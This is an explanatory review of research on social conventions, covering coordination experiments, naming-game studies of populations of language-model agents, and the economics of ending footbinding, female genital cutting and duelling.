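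A bad start doesn't always trap a group. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which groups escaped from low effort when the benefit of high effort rose for all their members at once. They also cite work by Hossain and colleagues on competing technologies, in which groups moved to the better one even after the researchers had forced them to start with the worse one. Whether a group stays stuck also depends on how much the first people to move stand to lose and how many others have to join them.

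### When a choice says who you are

In all these experiments, people who disagreed about blue and green still wanted to match each other. Efferson argues that this may not hold when a choice has become part of a group's identity, as wearing or refusing a face mask did for some people in the pandemic. People may then form two clusters, one eager to change and the other very reluctant, instead of having a spread of thresholds in which a few are ready to go first and others are ready to follow. In that case there may be no tipping point. If the reluctant people value their choice because the eager ones have rejected it, persuading the eager ones to change will make the reluctant ones more determined not to.

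Sönke Ehret and colleagues, including Efferson, tested the effect of identity with American participants around the time of the 2020 election. Every group had the same incentives to coordinate, but the options were labelled neutrally in some groups and with partisan political images in others. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs to favour another. Groups with neutral labels were slow to form a norm but quick to move to the new one. Groups with political labels formed a norm quickly but remained divided after the change, which left everyone worse off.

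Unlike the markers in the 2003 model, the partisan images gave people a reason to stick with a choice that kept them from matching.

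## Conventions among language-model agents

Computer scientists studied conventions among artificial agents long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz asked whether programs could settle on rules, such as which side of a path to use, without a designer choosing the rules. Their agents met in random pairs and switched to another option whenever it had recently earned them more in total than their current one. Populations of these agents ended up with a shared convention.

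An agent trained only by playing against copies of itself may learn a different convention from the group it later joins, such as keeping left when the group keeps right. In 2019 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich found that adding a small number of observations of the group's behaviour to this training made agents much more likely to learn the group's existing convention.

Raphael Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that even a pointless rule can help a group of learning agents. Their agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind that did harm only after a delay. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules. A taboo on any other harmless berry would presumably have worked as well.

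*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes neural networks that develop shared ways of communicating about images, even in large populations. Large language models differ from these networks in that they have trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including research on coordination games.

### Twenty-four copies of one model

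In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a version of the naming game. Each group consisted of copies of a single model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 from Meta, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. In the main version, a group had 24 agents and ten letters to use as names. Two randomly chosen agents played at a time. Each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't.

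The models kept no memory between games, so the prompt listed what both players had chosen and earned in the agent's last five games. It described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the model's task was to pick the letter that would earn Player 1 the most points. The prompt did not mention a group or that the partner kept changing. The letters appeared in a new random order each time. The model had to give its answer before its reasons, so that the wording of the reasons couldn't influence the choice.

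At first, agents rarely chose the same letter. Several letters were about equally common for a while, and then one spread to the whole group. Every model except Llama 2 reached a shared letter by round 15. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

After a single game, the agents behaved much like people who make the best reply to what they last saw. Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and changed it 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

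### How a group can favour a name that its members don't

When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A in their first game, and their groups then agreed on A. When the only letters were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, yet most groups settled on M.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
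|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced how it arises in Llama 3.1. When an agent had failed to match in its first two games, having switched letters between them, it next chose M 85% of the time if its last partner had chosen M, but chose Q only 45% of the time if its last partner had chosen Q. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M in the third game was 56%. Because the two letters are otherwise equally good, even this small lean makes M the better choice. Agents that choose M then match more often and keep choosing it.

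The agents are unbiased only when they have no history. The uneven responses come from the individual model, so testing a single copy with the right histories in its prompt could reveal them.

The evidence of collective bias is weaker for Claude than for the other models. Its groups split 26 to 14 between the two letters, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if each group were equally likely to settle on either letter.

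All 80 groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, even though M and Q had the same payoff. They did so only because the agents shared a bias toward it, but someone who saw 80 separate societies adopt the same custom might well conclude that it worked better than the alternative.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a group can reverse its members' initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents with no history preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of the bias also varied between models. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of agents running on two of the models settled on "her" and those running on two others settled on "his", although the agents' first choices were nearly identical.

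Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups, because a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one. Beyond a certain size, the same word won every time a group reached agreement. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This selection happens while the convention is forming, whereas in Young's model rare mistakes select among conventions over the long run.

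### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups held their conventions. They started each group with only one letter in every agent's history, then added agents that always chose the other letter. The last two columns of the table show the share of committed agents needed to change the convention. Centola's human groups needed about 25%, while the groups of language models needed from none to a two-thirds majority.

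When everyone else chooses Q, an agent that tries M loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so everyone choosing Q is an equilibrium. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned it even without any committed agents, which shows that they weren't simply following the payoffs.

Some of the differences between models may come from the experimental setup. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three games, and there were only three runs of each test. For the other models, a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

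Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that a committed minority can sometimes move a population to a new convention more easily by first moving it to an intermediate one.

### Agents that meet only their neighbours

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks, basing the agents' choices on the measured responses of four language models. The same word usually won on every network, with some exceptions. For example, when GPT-4o agents could all meet each other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of populations of 1,000 and in all larger ones. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of the time in populations of 1,000 and every time in populations of 100,000.

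The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depended on their position in the network. On the network with the most uneven numbers of contacts, the typical share was 3% if they were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave 16 agents three neighbours each and ten letters to choose from. Neighbours usually learned to match, but groups often kept several letters instead of agreeing on one, much as people did on Centola and Baronchelli's rings. Groups whose agents had longer memories kept more letters. Passaro's populations may have agreed more often because they had only two words and far more time.

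Language models may also depart from most threshold models of human behavior, which assume that people respond to the share of their contacts who do something. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small model whether it would share various political posts. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, it said yes at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had, it said yes 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. They could predict how far posts would spread through a network of these agents only by taking the number of contacts into account.

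### Can agents stand in for people?

Experiments with agents are much cheaper than experiments with people, so researchers would like to use agents in place of people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used 12 models and five well-known games to test whether they can.

In the naming game, groups of 24 agents chose among ten names. Ten of the twelve models formed a convention in at least 90% of their runs, and the other two never did. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect one. Detailed records survive for five of these six, and in all five, both agents in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list.

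All the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program had counted any unreadable answer as a vote for the first name. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, though they still settled on the same name. They evidently preferred the name itself, but the shared order had hidden how they reached agreement and made it look as if they hadn't negotiated at all.

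Even with shuffled lists, the agents that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming-game model, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Centola and Baronchelli's groups of 24 people also needed only about 264 interactions, although they could type any name they liked, so the agents' speed doesn't show that they are unlike people. The size of the gap also depends on the details of the model, since Ashery and colleagues found that their own version of the classical model converged about as fast as their agents. A better reason to doubt that the agents are like people is that many of them favoured the same name from the start.

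The agents also differed from people in how large a committed minority had to be to change the group's convention. Bin Tareaf compared them with a human range of 21% to 25% of the group. Of the seven models for which he could estimate a threshold, two needed 20%, which may not differ meaningfully from the human range, and five needed 30% or more. In one run, 6 committed agents among 24 (25%) converted the whole group in 162 interactions, but that run was chosen as an illustration because the minority won.

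Agents resembled people most at the start of a game. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, first-round contributions matched the human average for eight of the 11 models with enough data, but by the last round none did. Letting players punish each other usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared. This is a serious problem for using agents to study social norms, since many norms depend on how people respond to punishment.

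Trivial changes to the prompt sometimes had large effects. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when a sentence described its character, and in none when a table gave the same information. The wording of a question may have had a similar effect in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a language model checked whether a name was already on the hearer's list, but the prompt asked whether to *add* the name. One model often answered no for names already on its list. At the least random setting, its agents collected more than 30 names each and had not agreed on one by the end of the run.

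Bin Tareaf concludes that researchers can use agent societies to form hypotheses about people but not yet to test them. He used only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so his results may not apply to the most capable models. But GPT-5, a newer model, has also differed from people. When two people repeatedly describe the same picture to each other, they shorten the description by the second mention. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents shortened theirs much less, perhaps because their training rewarded them for being understood but not for being brief.

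### Does the agreement come from interaction?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents in Ashery's experiment may only have been reproducing research they had trained on. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

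They also object that the program itself discarded an agent's other names after a match, which made further matches on the same name more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents could choose any of the ten letters in every game, and the typical group still narrowed to three or fewer letters within about 200 interactions.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that when the models were asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, they always wrongly answered one player. If agents had rigidly followed their own advice to repeat any success, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. A committed minority couldn't have changed the convention either.

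The reply is convincing on this point because a model could learn from published research that groups tend to agree, but not that they will agree on M rather than Q. Bin Tareaf also found that a model's ability to name a game when asked didn't predict how it would play.

However, the reply doesn't fully resolve the simpler worry that copies of one model share the same preferences and so can agree without learning anything from each other, like Schelling's respondents who all thought of Grand Central Station. This is largely what happened when Llama 3 agents could choose A, and when Bin Tareaf's agents all saw the same list.

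Researchers can check whether agents already share a preference by looking at what they choose before they have any history. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert collected 2,000 such choices from their main model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found them spread almost evenly over the ten letters. Later choices followed what the agents' recent partners had done. When the researchers showed a sample of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5, it made the same choice as Gemini 95% of the time. Ashery's Llama 3 groups also agreed when the names were random strings that agents were about equally likely to choose at first. In these cases the agreement must have come from interaction, although a shared bias in how the agents responded to each other may have decided which name they settled on.

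How much the training data matter depends on the purpose of the experiment. Someone who wants to predict what a population of agents will do need not care where the agents learned to coordinate. But if a model's training data describe an experiment on people, the model reproducing the result is poor evidence that the result was right. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that human subjects present a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach an equilibrium in coordination games. They consider inventing a game that isn't in any model's training data. Researchers would then have to run the game with people too, to find out whether the agents had behaved like the people.

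## Footbinding and genital cutting: are harmful practices conventions?

Footbinding was extremely painful and left women crippled, yet in China it was normal for centuries. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that families bound their daughters' feet because other families did, much as drivers keep to the side of the road that others use. He also argued that the way footbinding ended showed how to end female genital cutting in Africa. Development agencies now spend millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this argument.

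### How footbinding lasted and how it ended

Binding began when a girl was about six to eight. The women of her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in tight bandages day and night, to shape it into a point about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died as a result.

The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem in praise of a dancer. Mackie suggests that it began as a way for emperors and rich men to stop their many wives and concubines from running away or taking lovers. Families who hoped to marry a daughter into a higher rank copied the palace, and the families below copied them. Mackie compares this to a theatre audience. If the front row stands up, everyone behind has to stand to see the stage, and they may keep standing long after the front row has left.

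By the nineteenth century, the usual explanation for footbinding was that a girl needed bound feet to marry properly, and even some people who thought the custom useless followed it for that reason. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and issued another edict against it in 1847, without success. A family that obeyed would have avoided the penalty, but its daughters would still have faced suitors who wanted bound feet.

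In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Reformers copied the idea, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also explained the harm binding did and pointed out that no other country did it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be figures for girls growing up at the time, since many older women still had bound feet. The new republic's 1912 ban on footbinding worked in many places.

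### The marriage game and the pledge

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues describe a simple version of the marriage game in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), and it fits footbinding equally well. Two families consider a match between their children, and the marriage goes ahead only if both follow the same practice. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to each family and binding lowers a family's payoff by 2.

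| | The other family binds | The other family doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind** | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |
| **Don't bind** | 0 | 10 |

If everyone binds, a family that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 8 to 0. If families meet at random, natural feet become the better choice once more than 40% of the others have stopped. A smaller group can still do well if its members marry each other, like the residents of A-town, and the promise about sons makes this possible. However, they then have fewer partners to choose from.

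Mackie draws a diagram that accounts for this drawback. He also assumes that bound feet are worth more when fewer girls have them, because they then give a girl an advantage over her rivals. The table uses invented numbers for a marriage market with 100 other families and sets the value of binding to zero when everyone does it.

| Other families that don't bind | Binding | Natural feet | Binding, after a campaign | Natural feet, after a campaign |
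|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Before any campaign, a family that pledges along with 20 others is exactly as well off as it was when everyone bound. Mackie calls this number *k*. If more families pledge, members are better off than before, and each new family gives the others more choice, so they have a reason to recruit.

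In the diagram, the temptation to break the pledge disappears only at the tipping point, when 34 others have natural feet. Mackie writes that it disappears at *k*, but with 20 others in the group, a member who broke the promise would still get 0.8 instead of 0. Until the tipping point, the group depends on the dishonour of breaking a public promise, which Mackie also mentions.

A campaign about the harm of binding makes binding less attractive and natural feet more attractive. In the example, this lowers the tipping point from 34 families to 17. The existing group is then large enough that everyone else will follow. Mackie therefore expects a campaign to change people's opinions long before it changes their behavior, and advises reformers to measure their progress by attitudes.

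### Did pledges or factories end footbinding?

The speed of the change fits a convention that tipped, but other causes can also act quickly. Mackie rejects general modernisation as the cause because the timing is wrong. Footbinding ended in the cities between about 1895 and 1912, whereas parents still arranged 54% of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938.

The anthropologist Hill Gates offered a more specific economic explanation. A girl with bound feet could not do heavy work in the fields, but she could sit and spin or weave. Gates surveyed Chinese women and found that binding had been more common where such work was available. Gates argued that it declined as cheap factory goods replaced what girls made at home. Almost none of the women remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding, so Gates doubted that the reform societies had mattered much outside the cities and the elite. Laurel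 Bossen and Gates later developed the argument in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), using interviews with about 1,800 elderly women.

Mackie replied that the two explanations are compatible. Gates also found that binding was necessary for a proper marriage, that it ended quickly wherever it ended, and that families openly weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against their need for heavy labour. Village families could also have followed the elite's example without hearing a reformer speak.

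The marriage game helps show where the explanations differ. Suppose a bound girl's spinning earns her family 1.5, which reduces the net cost of binding from 2 to 0.5. The threshold for natural feet is then 47.5%, and it falls to 40% when factories end those earnings. The lower threshold makes change easier, but if everyone still binds, no family gains by stopping first. So if villages gave up binding soon after factory yarn arrived, without pledges or an example to follow, the penalty in the marriage market must have been weaker than Mackie thought.

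One study suggests that the marriage penalty for unbound feet was weak. In 2012 Melissa Brown, Bossen, Gates and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips examined the marriages of more than 7,000 rural women and found that, in most regions, women with bound feet were no more likely than others to have married into a wealthier household. This is evidence against the view that binding helped women marry up. It is weaker evidence against a convention, which requires only that a girl who is unusual in her own marriage market does worse than her neighbours.

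The evidence about work also has limits. The women recalled their childhoods many decades later, and the trade that brought cheap yarn to a village could also have brought new ideas about footbinding. Still, handwork probably explains much about where rural families bound their daughters' feet. The evidence doesn't rule out a marriage convention, but it weakens the case that pledges ended footbinding across the country.

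### What a convention should look like in Sudan

Female genital cutting covers several procedures that injure or remove part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In the most severe, infibulation, the cutter also closes the wound so that only a small opening remains. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth.

Some of Mackie's evidence for a convention came from a 1980 survey of Somali university students. About 60% of both sexes thought cutting should end, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have their daughters cut. These students resemble the laboratory players who wanted green but kept choosing blue. One village on the Nile had switched from infibulation to a milder form of cutting around 1969. Some infibulated women there remained unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins, who had the milder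 form, found husbands.

If cutting is a coordination norm, nearly all families should cut or nearly none should in any group of families that marry each other. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Asking parents directly is unreliable, because they may guess that the interviewer disapproves. But families in Gezira almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early life. Traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. Most girls are cut in the summer before they start school, or earlier, so the researchers photographed the feet of nearly all the girls starting school, about 2,300 in total. Doctors giving the usual medical examination also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term for cutting.

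One community had a cutting rate of 100%, and the rest were between 0% and 100%. The rates rose smoothly from the lowest community to the highest, with no gap between a low group and a high group. A statistical model with two types of community fitted the data far worse than one in which every community had its own rate. Families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that didn't.

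One objection is that a village might contain two separate marriage pools, each with its own norm. Efferson and colleagues surveyed 2,458 adults and found that every community had some families who would refuse a marriage over cutting and some who wouldn't. They then extended the model to let families choose whether to insist on a match and sort themselves into separate pools. The extended model still had no stable mixture of cutting and non-cutting families within a community.

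They also tested how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. If there were two norms, the scores should have formed two clusters, wherever the boundaries between marriage pools lay. Instead, they formed a single cluster centred close to neutral. The test seems to have measured something real, since people in communities with more cutting tended to associate cutting more positively.

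The extended model still assumes that all families care equally about cutting itself, and this objection is harder to answer with these data. If some families think their religion requires cutting and others fear for their daughters' health, a community can settle at any mixture, even if everyone would rather do what the neighbours do. So the Sudanese results rule out communities trapped at one of two extremes, but they don't show that families ignore each other. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) interpret the results the same way in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*. They also describe a study of Burkina Faso by Lisa Novak, who estimated how ready families in each community were to stop. Some communities seemed to have a tipping point and others did not.

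Evidence that marriage gives families a reason to cut their daughters also varies by country. In Egypt, a radio campaign about the health risks made women who grew up within its range 13% less likely to have undergone cutting. Their bride prices were also 25% lower, which suggests that husbands' families valued cutting. A study in rural Ethiopia found no link between cutting and bride price.

### How differences between families change policy

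In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), Efferson, Vogt and Fehr modelled families that each have their own threshold, meaning the share of families that must stop cutting before they will stop too. Let *F*(*q*) be the share of families willing to stop when a share *q* has already stopped. If every family reconsiders each year, the share that has stopped by next year is *F*(*q*). If all families have the same threshold, that threshold is the population's tipping point, but if thresholds vary, there may be no tipping point.

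Suppose 20% of families will not cut whatever others do, 20% will always cut, and the thresholds of the other 60% are spread evenly from zero to 100%. If a share *q* of families do not cut one year, the share who do not cut the next year is *F*(*q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*. From any starting point, the community moves towards half the families cutting. If a programme persuaded 80% to stop for a year but left their thresholds unchanged, only 68% would refrain the following year, and the share would keep falling towards 50%.

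A programme can have a lasting effect if it changes what people want. The table shows the share of families who don't cut in the long run if a programme approaches 10% of families and those it persuades never cut again.

| Families the programme approaches | If all of them agree | If only a fifth of the firmest supporters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Those who already refuse to cut | 50% | 50% |
| A random sample | 61% | 57% |
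| The firmest supporters of cutting | 75% | 55% |

Programmes have traditionally worked with people who already favoured abandoning cutting, but this achieves nothing here, because those people would have refused to cut anyway. Converting the firmest supporters of cutting has the most influence on others, but they were the least likely to respond in a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr conclude that targeting a random sample is usually safest. The choice of target matters most when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If most families strongly favour cutting, few will follow the ones who stop, whomever the programme approaches.

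People also tend to mix with others who think as they do. This can help a small programme get started, but it usually stops the change from spreading far. Change is hardest when cutting has become part of a group's identity. In 1956 a council of male leaders in Kenya's Meru district, widely seen as tools of the colonial government, banned the practice. Thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades.

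### Public declarations

Mackie learned in 1998 that villagers in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had reinvented the pledge without knowing about the 1996 article. Many programmes now lead up to a festival where families publicly declare that they will stop cutting. The University of Zurich warned in its account of the Sudanese study that such declarations may simply gather families already inclined to stop. To find out whether declarations change anything, researchers have to compare communities that make them with similar ones that don't.

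Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, studied infibulation in Somalia, where 98% of women have undergone some form of cutting. More than 8,000 people in 141 communities attended meetings, voted in secret on whether to abolish infibulation, and guessed how the others had voted. On average they overestimated support for infibulation. In some communities the meeting ended there. In others the organisers announced the result, asked people who favoured abolition to step into a circle on the ground, or did both.

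Announcing the result reduced infibulation by 39% over two years. The fall was less than two percentage points because infibulation had already become rare among girls. The circle had no effect on average, and doing both worked no better than the announcement alone. La Ferrara (2025), in *Changing Harmful Norms*, gives the share of daughters who had undergone infibulation, grouping meetings by how much support for abolition people had expected.

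| | Expected more support | Expected less support |
|---|---|---|
| Secret vote only | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Result announced | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Circle | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Both | 3.3% | 4.1% |

In optimistic communities, more people stepped into the circle, and seeing them probably encouraged others. A nearly empty circle may have confirmed people's fears in the pessimistic communities. A few families could noticeably change such small percentages, so the apparent harm in the pessimistic communities is less certain than the benefit of announcing the vote.

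Public behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. In 81% of the Somali communities, at least as many people stepped into the circle as had voted for abolition in secret. In Bamako, the capital of Mali, people seem to exaggerate their support for cutting when asked openly. *Correcting Misperceptions About FGM*, the plan for a trial there, reports that women's beliefs about their neighbours are closer to these public statements than to the neighbours' private views. A secret ballot avoids both problems.

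A lighter version of the announcement had less effect in Ethiopia. Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,145 parents in five regions for *Does it matter what others think?*. About 41% thought girls in their village should undergo cutting, but on average parents believed that about half of their neighbours thought so. Among parents who disagreed with cutting, nearly half had a daughter who had been cut, and about a quarter of those with uncut daughters still planned to have them cut.

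Interviewers later told some of the parents how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting. Fathers became 8 percentage points less likely to say they planned to have a daughter cut, while mothers' plans did not change. Neither group changed its reported beliefs about the neighbours, so it isn't clear why the fathers responded. The effect on fathers was only partly robust to corrections for testing several outcomes, and plans may not predict what families do. An interviewer's news about another community probably also carries less weight than a vote people have just taken part in.

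### Duelling: disapproval without matching

The Somali announcement told people what others thought, without asking anyone for a promise. Its success suggests that fear of disapproval matters as well as the need to find a matching family. Duelling shows the role of disapproval more clearly, because a man could refuse a challenge without needing others to refuse too. Jindani and Young call duelling a costly social norm, meaning one that people follow to their own detriment because society prescribes it. Before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote that he opposed duelling on moral and religious grounds. He accepted the challenge because he thought his future influence in public life depended on "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular".

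The people whose opinion Hamilton feared did not have to duel themselves to despise a man who refused. The number of men who refused still mattered, because it affected what people inferred from a refusal. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people judge each other's motives from their actions. A gentleman who refuses a challenge looks like a coward if nearly all others accept, but if half of them refuse, he may be acting on principle.

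Changing what onlookers thought of a refusal would have been enough to end duelling. Ending a marriage convention also requires enough families to abandon the practice that their children can marry each other. Genital cutting may depend on both onlookers' opinions and marriage prospects. Mackie reports a Sudanese explanation of why facial scarring was disappearing while infibulation was not: a woman who gave up the scars lost her beauty, but one who gave up infibulation became shameful.

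### Is milder cutting a step towards none?

Most campaigns ask families to stop cutting altogether. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, asked whether a milder form of cutting makes stopping easier by splitting the change into two smaller steps, or harder by becoming the new norm.

In their model, a family's payoff is the value of its practice minus the penalties imposed by families who do something else. Suppose infibulation is worth 0, a milder form 3 and no cutting 5. Families who infibulate impose a penalty of 2 on those who choose the milder form and 6 on those who don't cut. Families who use the milder form impose a penalty of 1 on those who don't cut.

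| | If everyone else infibulates | If everyone else uses the milder form |
|---|---|---|
| Milder form | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| No cutting | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

When every family infibulates, each gets 0. A family that stopped cutting altogether would get −1, but one that switched to the milder form would get 1, so families switch. Once everyone has switched, giving up cutting raises a family's payoff from 3 to 4, so the milder form is a stepping stone. If the penalty for this last step were 3 instead of 1, giving up cutting would yield only 2, and families would keep the milder form. In general, a stepping stone requires the penalty for making the whole change at once to be larger than the sum of the penalties for the two steps.

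Somalia took the first step in the 1990s, when a less invasive form known as Sunna began to replace infibulation as the usual practice. Gulesci and colleagues tested in three ways whether the second step was likely to follow. In one test, they reasoned that if infibulating families punish the absence of cutting especially harshly, parents should be less likely to choose no cutting over Sunna when infibulation is common. In the data, parents were more likely to do so. All three tests suggested that Sunna would remain the norm unless something else changed. Mackie describes a similar case among Nubians in Egypt, who gave up infibulation as they mixed with other Egyptians but adopted their neighbours' milder cutting and kept it.

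When the researchers simulated a policy that moved 10% of the population from Sunna to no cutting, the rest eventually followed. This is encouraging, but so few Somali families leave their daughters uncut that the simulation extrapolates far beyond the data. If families differ in lasting ways, as they seem to in Sudan, the change could also stop with some families still cutting.

The Somali trial gives some evidence about the second step. In communities that heard the result of the vote, Sunna at first became more common as infibulation declined. But the share of daughters who were uncut and whose parents planned to keep them uncut rose from 3.6% to 6.8%. Most of these girls could still be cut later, so it will take several more years to know whether their parents keep to the plan.

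A programme in Sierra Leone tried to keep the ceremony and remove the cutting. Girls there are cut when they join Bondo, a women's society that also teaches them skills and gives them lasting friendships. In some communities, a local organisation encouraged people to replace the cut with another sign of membership. In others, it held discussions of the advantages and disadvantages of cutting. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that three years later, both approaches had reduced a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23%. A substitute can therefore work, but the discussions worked about as well without one.

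## Whether better norms displace worse ones: competition between groups and conflicts within them

Footbinding lasted for centuries before anyone organised against it. Some economists would expect competition to remove such a harmful custom much sooner. Oliver Williamson, for instance, wrote in 1985 that viable forms of economic organisation "ordinarily possess an efficiency advantage". Before asking whether better conventions replace worse ones, we need to know what makes one better than another. The table gives invented payoffs for three situations.

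| Situation | Everyone follows one convention | Everyone follows the other |
|---|---|---|
| The conventions are equally good (driving sides) | 10 each | 10 each |
| One is better for everyone (the A/B game) | 4 each | 3 each |
| They favour different people (leases) | Landlords 4, tenants 1 | 3 each |

In the top row, it doesn't matter which convention people adopt. In the middle row, each person in a population that stays at B gets 1 less per encounter than under the other convention, but the first person to switch sees their payoff fall from 3 to 0. In the bottom row, equal terms produce more in total, but landlords would lose by adopting them, so neither convention is better for everyone.

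### Copying the people next door

In a single mixed population, a better convention that starts out rare usually dies out. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), showed that it can spread if people live in separate groups and sometimes copy members of other groups. Members of a group that follows the better norm earn more, so people in neighbouring groups imitate them. If enough people in a neighbouring group do so, the norm becomes common enough to keep spreading there, and it can then pass from that group to the next.

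The A/B game shows when this works. Suppose everyone in one group chooses A, everyone in a second group chooses B, and people copy others in proportion to their earnings. A-choosers in the first group earn 4 and B-choosers in the second earn 3, so someone in the second group who observes one of each is a third more likely to copy the A-chooser. But anyone in the second group who switches to A while most others still choose B earns almost nothing, so hardly anyone copies them. If 5% of the people the second group observes belong to the first, A stalls at about 8% of the second group. If a little over 10% do, A keeps spreading until it takes over.

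B can also spread into the A group in the same way. The table shows how much contact each change needs, assuming the other group doesn't change in the meantime.

| Payoff when both choose A | A's threshold | Outside observation needed for A to take over the B group | Outside observation needed for B to take over the A group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 11% |

With the usual payoffs, then, the worse convention spreads more easily. If each group made 9% of its observations in the other, both would end up with B. If A's payoff were 5, both would end up with A. The outcome switches from B to A at a payoff of about 4.5, where A's threshold is still 55%. Copying between groups can therefore partly offset the disadvantage of a high threshold.

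A norm can also benefit everyone in a group, including people who don't follow it. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms* points out that this benefit doesn't affect how the norm spreads within the group, because it raises everyone's payoff equally. It can affect the norm's spread when people compare themselves with outsiders. In one of the script's simulations, the better norm had a threshold of one third and started at 60% in one group and 10% in the other. When 1% of observations were between groups, the groups stayed different, but at 2% the better norm took over both.

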